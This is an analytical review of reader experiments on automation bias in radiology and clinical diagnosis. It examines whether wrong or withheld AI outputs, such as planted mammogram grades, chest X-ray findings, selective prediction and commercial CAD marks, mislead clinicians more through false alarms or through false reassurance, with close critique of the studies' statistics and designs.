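In their abstract, Dratsch and colleagues report results by direction only for suggestions that were too high. For these false alarms, the "degree of bias" score was 4.0 for beginners, 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists (p = 0.044 compared with beginners) and 1.2 for very experienced ones (p = 0.009 compared with beginners). Because the abstract gives no separate scores for suggestions that were too low, readers can't tell from it whether false alarms swayed radiologists more than false reassurance did.

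A reader who sees only these scores could easily take them as evidence of a bias toward false alarms. News coverage doesn't settle this, because the accuracy figures in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) combine both directions.

The rates AuntMinnieEurope gives for the Milan experiment also combine suggestions that were too high with those that were too low. If half of the 180 altered suggestions were too high and half too low, the 65 that radiologists followed could have been 45 in one direction (50%) and 20 in the other (22%), with the same overall rate.

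Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of the two directions. Four of their wrong suggestions were too high and four too low, and in each group three were off by one category and one by two. The radiologists' own grade was too low 73% of the time when the suggestion was too low, and too high 58% of the time when the suggestion was too high. The paper's other percentages imply that radiologists gave the correct grade after about a fifth of the low suggestions and more than a third of the high ones.

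This 15-point gap comes from readings of only four breasts in each direction, so a single unusual image can move the average a long way. A test that treated every reading as independent would miss this and find the gap highly significant. One of the four false alarms, on mammogram 10, had no visible effect on the radiologists' average error. If, for instance, 30% of them graded that breast too high, they must have graded the other three too high about 67% of the time, and leaving out mammogram 10 would shrink the gap from 15 points to six.

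The two sets of images also differed in their true grades. The researchers used category 2 for all normal breasts, so the suggestions that were too low were presumably for breasts graded 3 or higher. The false alarms that radiologists accepted were all for breasts graded 2 or 3. One set may be harder for radiologists to read than the other, whatever the AI suggests.

When radiologists departed from a correct suggestion, they graded too high more than twice as often as too low, mostly on breasts graded 2, where there is little room to go lower. So they would have given some of the grades that match the false alarms without any prompting, and the same is probably true of the false reassurances. Readings in which radiologists never clicked the button are a poor baseline, because radiologists tended to skip the suggestions on obviously normal or abnormal cases.

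The other experiment with results for both directions is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, from October 2026. Atman and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 written case descriptions, with no images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the fictional cases, and two breast radiologists edited them and agreed on the correct answers. Five cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant. Each case had two versions, one with a fitting AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case, chosen at random.

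Half of the residents were in their first three years of training. The others were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation. The table shows how often they recommended the correct management. Each percentage comes from 25 answers.

| Case | Early-stage, AI correct | Early-stage, AI wrong | Advanced, AI correct | Advanced, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant (wrong estimate too low) | 92% | 48% | 88% | 96% |
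| Benign (wrong estimate too high) | 76% | 48% | 96% | 92% |
| Intermediate | 64% | 40% | 88% | 80% |

Early-stage residents' accuracy fell by 44 points on malignant cases (p < 0.001) and by 28 points on benign ones (p = 0.131). The larger drop on malignant cases suggests that beginners defer more to false reassurance, but case type did not significantly predict automation bias in the researchers' regression. The estimated odds of bias were 1.13 times as high for benign cases as for malignant ones (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 2.91).

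Both results can hold. When the AI was wrong, early-stage residents chose the correct management equally often on malignant and benign cases, in 12 of 25 answers each. Their accuracy fell further on malignant cases only because they did better on those cases when the AI's estimate was correct, with 23 right answers compared with 19 on benign cases. Automation bias, as the researchers defined it, could occur only when the estimate was wrong.

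The AI's advice may have raised the 92% figure. In the same 25 answers, early-stage residents assigned a correct BI-RADS category only 44% of the time. Some may have recommended a biopsy because the AI gave a high risk, without recognising the description as malignant. If so, part of the 44-point fall came from losing useful advice. As in Cologne, no one answered the cases without AI, so we don't know how large that part is.

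There were also only 25 answers in each cell, so a single answer changes a cell's result by four percentage points. The two falls have very different p-values, but the difference between them is 16 points, with a rough 95% interval from −18 to 50. To detect a true difference of that size reliably, the researchers would have needed more than 200 answers in each cell, even if each resident's several answers were independent.

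The regression might also have missed an asymmetry that affected only beginners, because it estimated one effect of case type for all 20 residents, and the advanced ones rarely deferred in either direction. Atman and colleagues caution that the study may have been too small to detect an effect of case type. The confidence interval is consistent with odds of bias more than twice as high in either direction.

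The intermediate cases could have provided a better test, because estimates for them can be too high or too low, but the published results combine the two kinds of error.

The amount of deference the study found also depended on which outcome was measured. When the AI was wrong but residents still assigned the correct BI-RADS category, they changed their management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. They assigned the wrong category but chose the correct management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

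### Whether experience protects

More experienced participants deferred less in three of the four experiments, though by very different amounts. In the written cases, the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high for advanced residents as for early-stage residents (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30). In Cologne, radiologists with almost 11 years of mammography experience still graded most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

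Fifth-year residents may have seemed less susceptible than veteran radiologists because the errors were easier to spot in the written cases. That is likelier than a real difference in susceptibility. A resident who reads a description of a typical benign mass and then sees a high cancer risk can easily notice the contradiction. On a mammogram, the radiologist first has to decide what the mass looks like, and the suggestion may also influence that decision. The advanced residents did notice the errors, and their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents.

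The difference was smaller in the Milan experiment. When the wrong suggestion appeared first, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), and the most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). Each group had only two radiologists, so two other pairs could easily have reversed the order.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment on brain scans, included the unaided readings that the Cologne study lacked. Wrong AI marks made inexperienced readers much less likely to rate a scan "unremarkable". Moderately experienced readers gave that rating in 18 of 30 readings without the AI and 14 with it, while very experienced readers gave it in 19 both times. This supports the view that experience protects against false alarms, but the experiment did not test false reassurance.

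Of the planted-grade experiments, only the one with written cases has figures on whether experience protects more against false alarms or false reassurance. When the AI was wrong, advanced residents chose the correct management more often than early-stage residents, by 44 percentage points on benign cases and 48 on malignant ones. Some of that advantage was general skill, at least on benign cases, where advanced residents were also 20 points ahead when the AI was correct. The figures don't suggest that training protects against only one of these errors.

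Low confidence may explain why beginners defer. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced radiologists in Cologne rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own grading skill at a median of 2. Accepting the AI's answer is consistent with those beliefs, and someone who held them would accept it whether it was higher or lower than their own.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant effect of experience, either with mammography or with AI, but they may have missed one because of how they measured error. They reported average errors of 0.05 and 0.06 categories for radiologists with low and high experience of AI, which only makes sense if grades that were too high cancelled out grades that were too low. They also balanced the eight planted errors between too high and too low. A radiologist who followed all eight would therefore have an average error of zero,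 as would one who rejected all eight, if they graded everything else correctly. This average can reveal a tendency to grade too high or too low, but not how susceptible a radiologist is to wrong suggestions in general.

### Heatmaps and attitudes toward AI

The radiologists in Milan followed wrong suggestions about half as often when they could also see a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. On unaltered examinations, accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps and 86.2% unaided.

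The benefit was smaller in the adjusted analysis than these raw rates suggest. The odds ratio was 0.56 for suggestions that came first, which would lower a rate of 36.1% only to about 24%. The heatmap round was also the last of the three, so the radiologists had already read every examination twice and may have learned that the AI was sometimes wrong.

The heatmaps may also have helped radiologists notice the planted errors. The researchers changed the suggested category after the AI had analysed the image. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it would still have reflected the original assessment, and a radiologist who saw a suggestion of 4 beside a heatmap that fitted a 3 would have had a clue that something was wrong. Real errors would not give this clue, because the heatmap comes from the same misjudgment as the category.

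Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference between three groups of radiologists. One group saw only the AI's suggestion, another could also open a heatmap, and the third could open both a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand. Radiologists opened them for 83% of the mammograms where they were available, but kept them open for only 13% of the reading time, and they rarely looked at the chart. If the researchers compared the groups by the same average error, in which opposite errors cancel out, they could have missed a benefit like the one in Milan.

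They also tried to change radiologists' attitudes to AI. Before the task, some radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, some about its weaknesses and some about both, and a fourth group watched none. Average errors did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers did not report the videos' effects separately for suggestions that were too high and too low, so the reported results don't show whether a warning about AI makes radiologists warier of an all-clear than of an alert.

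### From planted errors to real ones

The main advantage of planting errors is control. A researcher can make overestimates and underestimates equal in number and size, whereas real software might produce many small overestimates and a few large underestimates, or make one kind of error mostly on difficult images. With random assignment, as in the written cases, the same case can also appear with a correct suggestion for some readers and a wrong one for others, so a difference between the two groups must come from the suggestion. None of the four experiments reported how readers responded to the same image when some saw a suggestion that was too high and others saw one that was too low, although the method makes this easy.

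The rates don't apply to clinical practice. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the Cologne test cases, 30% of the Milan examinations and half of the written ones. Sánchez points out that the Cologne error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the study shows that readers are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't estimate how susceptible they are in routine screening. Frequent errors could make readers more suspicious than they would be at work, but the ten correct suggestions at the start in Cologne could have made them more trusting.

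Balanced errors also remove the excess of false alarms that gives radiologists in screening good reason to doubt alerts. The radiologists who saw four suggestions that were too high and four that were too low had no such reason to distrust one direction more. The experiment was therefore suited to detecting a preference they already had, but it could not reproduce what radiologists learn from months of false alarms. Radiologists who deferred equally to high and low suggestions in the laboratory might not do so at work.

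Planted errors can also fall on different kinds of cases than real ones. Real software tends to miss faint cancers, which are also hard for radiologists to see, but a researcher can attach a wrong "benign" to any cancer, including an obvious one that a radiologist would never dismiss. If many of the planted errors are on obvious cancers, the experiment will underestimate how often radiologists accept real software's false reassurances. The same applies to false alarms if the software tends to flag harmless findings that also look suspicious to people.

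The readers also knew that their answers could not affect a patient or lead to a lawsuit, so the experiments could show a stronger bias toward false reassurance than would occur in a clinic.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Deference to a deliberately wrong grade may therefore reflect how clinicians take advice in general, so it probably matters less that the AI in Cologne was fictional.

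In all four experiments, readers saw an explicit grade or risk estimate that they could disagree with, and the written cases also described the abnormality. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists miss cancers that detection software leaves unmarked.

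## Experiments with wrong yes-or-no findings and withheld output

Many programs report only whether they have found an abnormality, without giving a grade. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested wrong answers of this kind, both missed abnormalities and false alarms. Six radiologists at one institution, all listed as authors, read 90 chest X-rays and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed a single lung cancer. The radiologists read the full set four times, at least a month apart. They had no AI the first time, which provided unaided readings of the same images that the Cologne experiment lacked.

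In the other three sessions, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed they were evaluating several AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen all the answers. These answers were correct for 78 patients, wrongly "normal" for four with cancer and wrongly "abnormal" for eight without it. One radiologist partly saw through the cover story, so the researchers analysed only the other five radiologists' results.

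The table shows how often the radiologists made the wrong decision about those 12 patients, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Session | Cancer not followed up (AI wrongly "normal") | Needless CT (AI wrongly "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
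| AI result kept, suspicious area outlined | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Every increase over the session without AI was significant except the last one for needless CTs (p = 0.052). Wrong answers therefore misled radiologists in both directions.

### Points, odds and overturned answers

Whether wrong positive or wrong negative AI findings misled the clinicians more depends on how one measures the change. These figures are for the session in which the AI result was kept and nothing was outlined.

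| Measure | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the error rate | 30 points | 35 points |
| Factor by which the odds of an error rose | 18 | 5.8 |
| Minimum share of correct unaided answers overturned | 31% | 71% |

Measured in percentage points, false alarms raised the error rate slightly more than false reassurance did, but false reassurance raised the odds of error three times as much. The last row shows each rise divided by the share of unaided answers that were correct. By that measure, false alarms overturned more than twice as large a share of correct answers as false reassurance did.

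The measures disagree because the unaided error rates were so different. Without AI, the radiologists caught the four cancers in nearly all of their readings, but they ordered a CT in about half of their readings of the eight patients without cancer. That second error rate, 51.4%, could rise by at most 48.6 points, so a rise of 35 points was most of the possible increase. The rise from 2.7% to 33% for missed cancers left most answers correct, but it was a very large increase in odds because the starting odds were so close to zero.

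The radiologists had reason to order CTs freely. The researchers had told them that the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75 and that the set was enriched, and an extra scan does much less harm than a missed lung cancer. Bernstein and colleagues write that they planted the AI's errors on cases the radiologists would probably get right, which may have weakened its influence. That description fits the four cancers the AI missed but not its eight false alarms, on which unaided radiologists did no better than chance.

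The threefold gap in odds is also very uncertain. The unaided miss rate comes from only 20 readings (five radiologists and four images), so a single miss would be 5%. If the true rate were 16%, the top of its confidence interval, false reassurance would have multiplied the odds of an error by only 2.6, less than the false alarms did. If the false alarms had multiplied the odds by 18, as false reassurance did, needless CTs would have risen to 95% instead of 86%, a difference of about four readings out of 40. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed. A rough calculation from their p-values gives a range of 0.3 to 35 for the ratio between the two effects.

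Even a real gap in that direction would not necessarily be a bias, because an ideal reader would also respond more strongly to "normal". The simulated AI had a sensitivity of 91% (41 of 45 cancers) and a specificity of 82% (37 of 45 patients without cancer), so a "normal" answer divides the odds of cancer by about 9, while an "abnormal" answer multiplies them by about 5. The radiologists knew only that each program scored above 0.85 on a common measure of accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* claims that over-reliance is strongest when a machine calls a case normal. These results fit that claim when measured in odds, but not when measured in percentage points or overturned answers.

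### Keeping the result and outlining the suspicious area

Some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, so a radiologist who overrules the AI leaves a record of the disagreement. Mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who overruled a correct flag, so a permanent record should make radiologists who fear a lawsuit defer more, mainly to false alarms.

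The experiment doesn't show that pattern. Keeping the result raised the rate of needless CTs from 80.5% to 86.0% (p = 0.03) and the rate of missed cancers from 26.7% to 33.0% (p = 0.13). Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the two were about the same size, at 5.5 and 6.3 percentage points (odds ratios of 1.5 and 1.4). The radiologists also knew that no patient or lawyer would see their answers, so the experiment may have underestimated the effect of a real record.

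Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04) when suspicious areas were outlined, even though none of the four cancers had an outline, because outlines appeared only when the AI's answer was "abnormal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that outlines saved the radiologists effort on the flagged images and left them more attention for the rest. But the session with outlines always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could have produced the same improvement.

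Needless CTs fell only from 86.0% to 80.5% with outlines (p = 0.19), although outlines should also make false alarms easier to dismiss. The radiologists may have ordered some CTs without believing the AI. The researchers recorded the recommendation and the radiologist's confidence in it, but not how strongly the radiologist suspected cancer.

### Wrong predictions in cases of respiratory failure

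Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, ran a much larger experiment with wrong predictions in both directions. They also tested what happens when participants are told that the AI is withholding a prediction. A revised version of the paper is titled *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

The 259 participants worked in nine US states, and nearly all practised hospital medicine. About 70% were attending physicians and a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each judged nine cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from a set of 45 based on real patients. Each case contained the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each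 contributing to the respiratory failure. A rating of 50 or more counted as a diagnosis. They then chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

Everyone judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's scores. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that the researchers expected to do harm. The errors came from a real model, which made 135 predictions over all 45 patients, and the main analysis covers the 28 on which it did worst, with an average accuracy of 10%. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

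| | No AI | Mostly wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated for an absent condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated for a present condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnosed with an absent condition | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Not diagnosed with a present condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions significantly increased both kinds of treatment error. False alarms had the larger effect in both percentage points and odds. Needless treatment rose by 15 points and missed treatment by 10, and their odds rose by factors of 1.8 and 1.5, respectively. The gap was wider for diagnosis, at 16 points against 5. Both scales give the same ordering because the unaided error rates were much closer together than in the chest X-ray experiment.

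The lean toward false alarms is still weak evidence of a directional asymmetry. The researchers did not test the difference between the two effects, and the estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for needless treatment with wrong predictions runs from 28% to 79%. The false alarms and false reassurances also involved different patients and conditions, so one set may have been harder to judge than the other.

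The clinicians judged whole cases rather than images alone, so a physician who accepted a false alarm about pneumonia may have misread the X-ray, or may have read it correctly and given more weight to a fever. The participants also weren't radiologists, whose job would have been to report the X-ray rather than choose a drug. The experiment shows how clinicians respond to wrong predictions in diagnosis generally, and we can only infer how it applies to image reading.

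### What happened when the AI withheld its prediction

Selective prediction means hiding an AI's unreliable predictions. People who propose it as a safeguard commonly assume that clinicians who see no prediction will decide as they would without AI. When the AI announced that it was deferring, false positives in treatment decisions returned to 41%, consistent with that assumption, but false negatives stayed at 42%, significantly above the 31% without AI. About 11 more of every 100 patients who needed a treatment therefore went without it.

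The fairest comparison is between the two randomly assigned groups, who saw the same kinds of cases at the same stage of the survey. Replacing the prediction with a message of abstention reduced needless treatment from 55% to 41%, but missed treatment was about as common after a wrong low score as after the message (41% and 42%).

The comparison with no AI is less reliable because the cases without AI always came first. If clinicians grew tired or less inclined to treat as the survey went on, missed treatment would have risen in a similar way. A third group that judged all nine cases without AI would have shown whether this happened.

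When the AI withheld its prediction, missed diagnoses were seven points higher than without AI, and false diagnoses were seven points lower. These changes largely offset each other in overall diagnostic accuracy, which was 62%, compared with 63% without AI. Neither the rise nor the fall was significant on its own, but together they suggest that clinicians had raised their threshold for diagnosing disease, with no change in skill. The treatment decisions fit this explanation less well, because missed treatments rose with no matching fall in needless ones. Treatment accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% without AI, though that difference was not significant.

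### Why abstention may look like an all-clear

Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations, including that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians to answer a question about what deferral meant. The correct answer was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But a clinician who can choose the right answer may still feel reassured by the message a few minutes later, while working through a case.

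Clinicians are used to drug alerts and detection marks, where the absence of an alert or mark means that the software found nothing. They may therefore read "the model defers to you" as "the model found nothing". *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for assessing clinical AI, calls the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low-risk score as active reassurance "AI Omission Trust".

Another explanation is that the scores still on display drew attention away from the hidden one. Suppose the screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia. Heart failure already explains the patient's breathlessness, so the clinician may give pneumonia little thought, although the patient could have both. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. If they are right, missed treatments should be most common when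 another condition has a high score, and abstention should do less harm in software for a single disease.

They also suggest that deferral made cases seem harder and so pushed clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research associates with more diagnostic errors. This explanation is weaker because the average difficulty rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, and slower thinking doesn't obviously explain why misses rose but false diagnoses did not.

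Conditions were present in roughly a third of all 135 predictions, but in about half of the 28 that the AI could withhold. Deferral was therefore a sign that the condition was more likely than usual. The clinicians had no way of knowing this, but their extra misses cannot have been a rational adjustment to what the message implied.

Prior experience with AI may limit the rise in missed treatment when a prediction is withheld. Among clinicians who had used AI in practice, the rate of missed treatment was 35% without AI and 37% with the prediction withheld. Among those who had not, it rose from 30% to 43%. The researchers did not test this difference because the subgroups were too small. Missed treatment rose by about ten percentage points both among physicians and among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, so length of training made no visible difference.

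In an earlier experiment, people were more accurate when told that the AI had deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI was too uncertain to classify any of the 80 photographs. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the AI had deferred. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy, because people followed it more readily when it was wrong. Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder.

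Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. The wildlife task had a single question, so when the AI deferred, there were no other AI answers on the screen to draw attention. An empty photograph also lacks the associations of a finding that a patient is healthy. The main wildlife results were accuracy figures, which combine missed animals with false sightings. Accuracy figures would also have made abstention look almost harmless in the diagnoses of respiratory failure.

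### Hiding uncertain output as a safeguard

Taken at face value, the treatment results indicate that selective prediction guards only against false alarms. It would suit software whose unreliable predictions mostly overstate disease. Hiding predictions that mostly understate disease would help little, because clinicians miss about as many patients when the prediction is hidden as when they see the wrong one.

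Simulations are poorly suited to showing how withheld output affects clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that suppressing a model's weak predictions could make clinicians and AI together more accurate than clinicians alone, but it assumed the rates at which clinicians accept AI recommendations rather than measuring them. If a withheld prediction makes clinicians less likely to diagnose disease, a simulation that treats them as unaided will underestimate how often they miss it.

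Real software would also be worse at choosing which predictions to hide. Jabbour and colleagues knew the correct diagnoses and picked the harmful predictions by hand. A working system has to rely on the model's uncertainty, and Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner found in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) that withholding predictions this way can substantially worsen performance on intensive-care data. The models' confidence did not match their accuracy, and the mismatch varied by class. If a model is underconfident mainly when disease is present, it will hide correct warnings more often than correct all-clears. Clinicians who read a missing prediction as reassurance would then worsen the effect of this imbalance.

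The danger could be greater in screening, where an uncertain prediction usually means a higher risk than average. In an invented example, software sorts 10,000 mammograms, 50 of which show cancer, as follows:

| Software's assessment | Women | Cancers | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently low | 9,000 | 5 | 0.06% |
| Uncertain, so withheld | 700 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Confidently high | 300 | 35 | 12% |

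A woman whose result the software withholds has nearly three times the average risk of 0.5%. A radiologist who mistakes the withheld result for a low one will underestimate her risk about 25-fold. If the screen stays blank for both low and withheld results, the radiologist can't tell the two groups apart, and women with a blank screen have an average risk of 0.15%. An explicit message makes it possible to distinguish the groups, and it could also state how often women with withheld results turn out to have cancer. None of these experiments tested such a message.

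Abstention can also change how people respond to the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised them or sometimes abstained at random. The quality of the advice was the same in both conditions. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own judgment. People who did not consider themselves expert tended to accept less.

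If radiologists respond like the self-described experts, software that abstains could make them more likely to follow the errors it still displays. In the respiratory cases, the 107 predictions that the AI always showed were 91% accurate. Clinicians' treatment accuracy on these was 81% when the AI never abstained and 83% when it sometimes did. Those figures combine correct and incorrect predictions, so they don't show whether clinicians followed the remaining errors more often, or in which direction.

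## Reader studies using the real errors of detection software

Researchers can study deference without planting errors by collecting images that commercial detection software got wrong and comparing how clinicians read them with and without its output. These are errors that clinicians meet in practice, such as missed faint cancers and false alarms on healthy tissue that looks suspicious. But the misses all occur in patients with disease and the false alarms mostly in healthy patients, so the two sets of images may differ in difficulty.

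### Cancers that the software left unmarked

An early study, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), followed up a British trial of CAD, the image-marking software that preceded today's AI. The trial's 50 readers had been neither more nor less accurate with CAD than without it. For the follow-up, the researchers assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The software had marked the cancer in only 10 of the 30. In another 11 it had marked only other parts of the image, and in nine it had marked nothing.

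Twenty readers who knew the software from the trial read the set with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To find out whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same mammograms without the software. The last column of the table gives the odds of recall with CAD divided by the odds without it.

| Mammograms | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD | Change in odds |
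|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% | × 0.47 |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 66% | 53% | × 0.58 |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% | × 0.31 |
| Healthy, false marks | 13% | 8% | × 0.58 |
| Healthy, no marks | 12% | 6% | × 0.47 |

Recall fell most for cancers with no marks at all. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too soon. Others may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software had not marked it, which would mean they were using a detection aid for diagnosis. The readers also seem to have had little idea how often the software was wrong. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

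But the readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly, which missing marks can't explain. The two groups were made up of different people, with radiologists accounting for 12 of the 20 readers with CAD but only 6 of the 19 without it. The researchers couldn't assign readers at random because they planned the comparison only after seeing the results from the group with CAD. If that group was simply less inclined to recall anyone, with about half the other group's odds of recall for every image, that would explain most of the table.

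Recall fell more for unmarked cancers than for those the software marked correctly, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. After consulting six experienced readers, the researchers classed six of the cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram, four of them unmarked. Excluding those six, recall of unmarked cancers fell from 54% to 33%. This multiplies the odds of recall by 0.42, close to the 0.47 for correctly marked cancers.

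Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, later avoided the problem of different readers by reanalysing the original trial, in which readers had seen the cases both with and without CAD. They traced which spots each reader had marked on the mammograms of 59 women with cancer. Readers were less likely to detect a cancer when the software had left it unmarked, and more likely to classify a harmless spot as cancer when the software had marked it. The same group of readers therefore deferred to the software in both directions. The researchers think such opposing effects explain why the trial's averages hardly changed.

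All of these women had cancer, so the analysis doesn't show how often a false mark led to the recall of a healthy woman. Counting recalls can also hide errors. Among the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, about 13.5% of the recalls were based on a spot other than the cancer. If a reader overlooks an unmarked cancer but recalls the woman because of a false mark elsewhere, the reader has deferred to both of the software's errors, yet the study scores the answer as correct.

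Marking software can also lead radiologists to recall more women, both with and without cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found between screening rounds. The software marked 82% of the mammograms without cancer. With its help, the radiologists' recall rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% for women with cancer and from 16.9% to 23.9% for those without. The odds of recall rose by a factor of about 1.5 in both groups, so the radiologists had become more willing to recall everyone, with no sign that they could better tell cancer from healthy tissue. Evidently, radiologists don't always ignore the software's marks even when many are false.

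### Ten screening readers and a commercial AI

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested both directions of bias with a current AI product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with marks from Lunit's software. The researchers had chosen the cases based on how the AI performed on them. It had missed 14 cancers, wrongly marked 14 healthy women, and been right about the other 26 cancers and six healthy women. The reference standard was pathology or three years of follow-up.

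The abstract reports that median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, while median specificity on the false alarms rose from 21% to 39%. Restated as recalls, the results look like this:

| Mammograms | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, missed by the AI | 71% | 39% | × 0.26 |
| Healthy, falsely marked by the AI | 79% | 61% | × 0.42 |

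Many people have taken this as a clear asymmetry. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser contrasts the experienced readers' good judgment about false marks with their automation bias when the software missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should set their thresholds to minimise misses, since "human readers may dismiss false-positive suggestions".

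Recalls fell in both rows, which a general reluctance to recall could explain. Suppose the readers had ignored the AI but had become less willing to recall anyone for some other reason, so that the odds of recall fell to a third of their previous level for every image. They would then have recalled 45% of the women with missed cancers and 56% of the women with false marks. The actual figures are 39% and 61%. Each reader judged 14 images of each type, so a single image accounts for seven percentage points, and both actual figures are within one image of the hypothetical ones. The two results together are therefore weak evidence that readers treat the two directions differently.

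The order of the rounds could have caused such a reluctance. Every reader read without AI first, and no group read the images twice without it. In the unaided round, the median reader recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women whom the AI later marked. A reader who later suspected that this was too many might have recalled fewer women in the next round, with or without AI. The AI could also have made readers less willing to recall women in general, even if they didn't defer to any particular mark. In the enriched test set of *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%.

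The order of rounds is unlikely to explain the whole effect. AuntMinnie reports p-values of 0.002 for the missed cancers and 0.004 for the false alarms. With only ten readers, values that low are possible only if nearly all of them moved in the same direction, and a fall of 32 points is a lot to attribute to a second reading by people with 14 years' experience. The AI probably caused these readers to miss some cancers, but it is uncertain how many, and whether its false marks did less damage than its misses.

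Recalls among the women with the 26 correctly marked cancers could show whether readers had simply become stricter or were following the AI. Stricter readers should have recalled fewer of these women too, whereas readers following the AI should have recalled at least as many as before. The abstract doesn't give the readers' sensitivity on these cancers.

#### The low threshold for a mark

The AI marked any region that scored at least 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, so some of its false alarms had very low scores. AuntMinnie reproduces one of them, a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers recalled this woman without AI, but only two did with the marks.

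Those readers may have been deferring to the AI rather than resisting it. A radiologist who already suspects cancer could reasonably find a score of 35 out of 100 reassuring and change "recall" to "no recall", even though the study counts the mark as a false positive. The AI may also have marked something else and left the spot that worried the radiologist unmarked. In either case, the rise in specificity would partly reflect the same trust in the AI that led readers to miss cancers.

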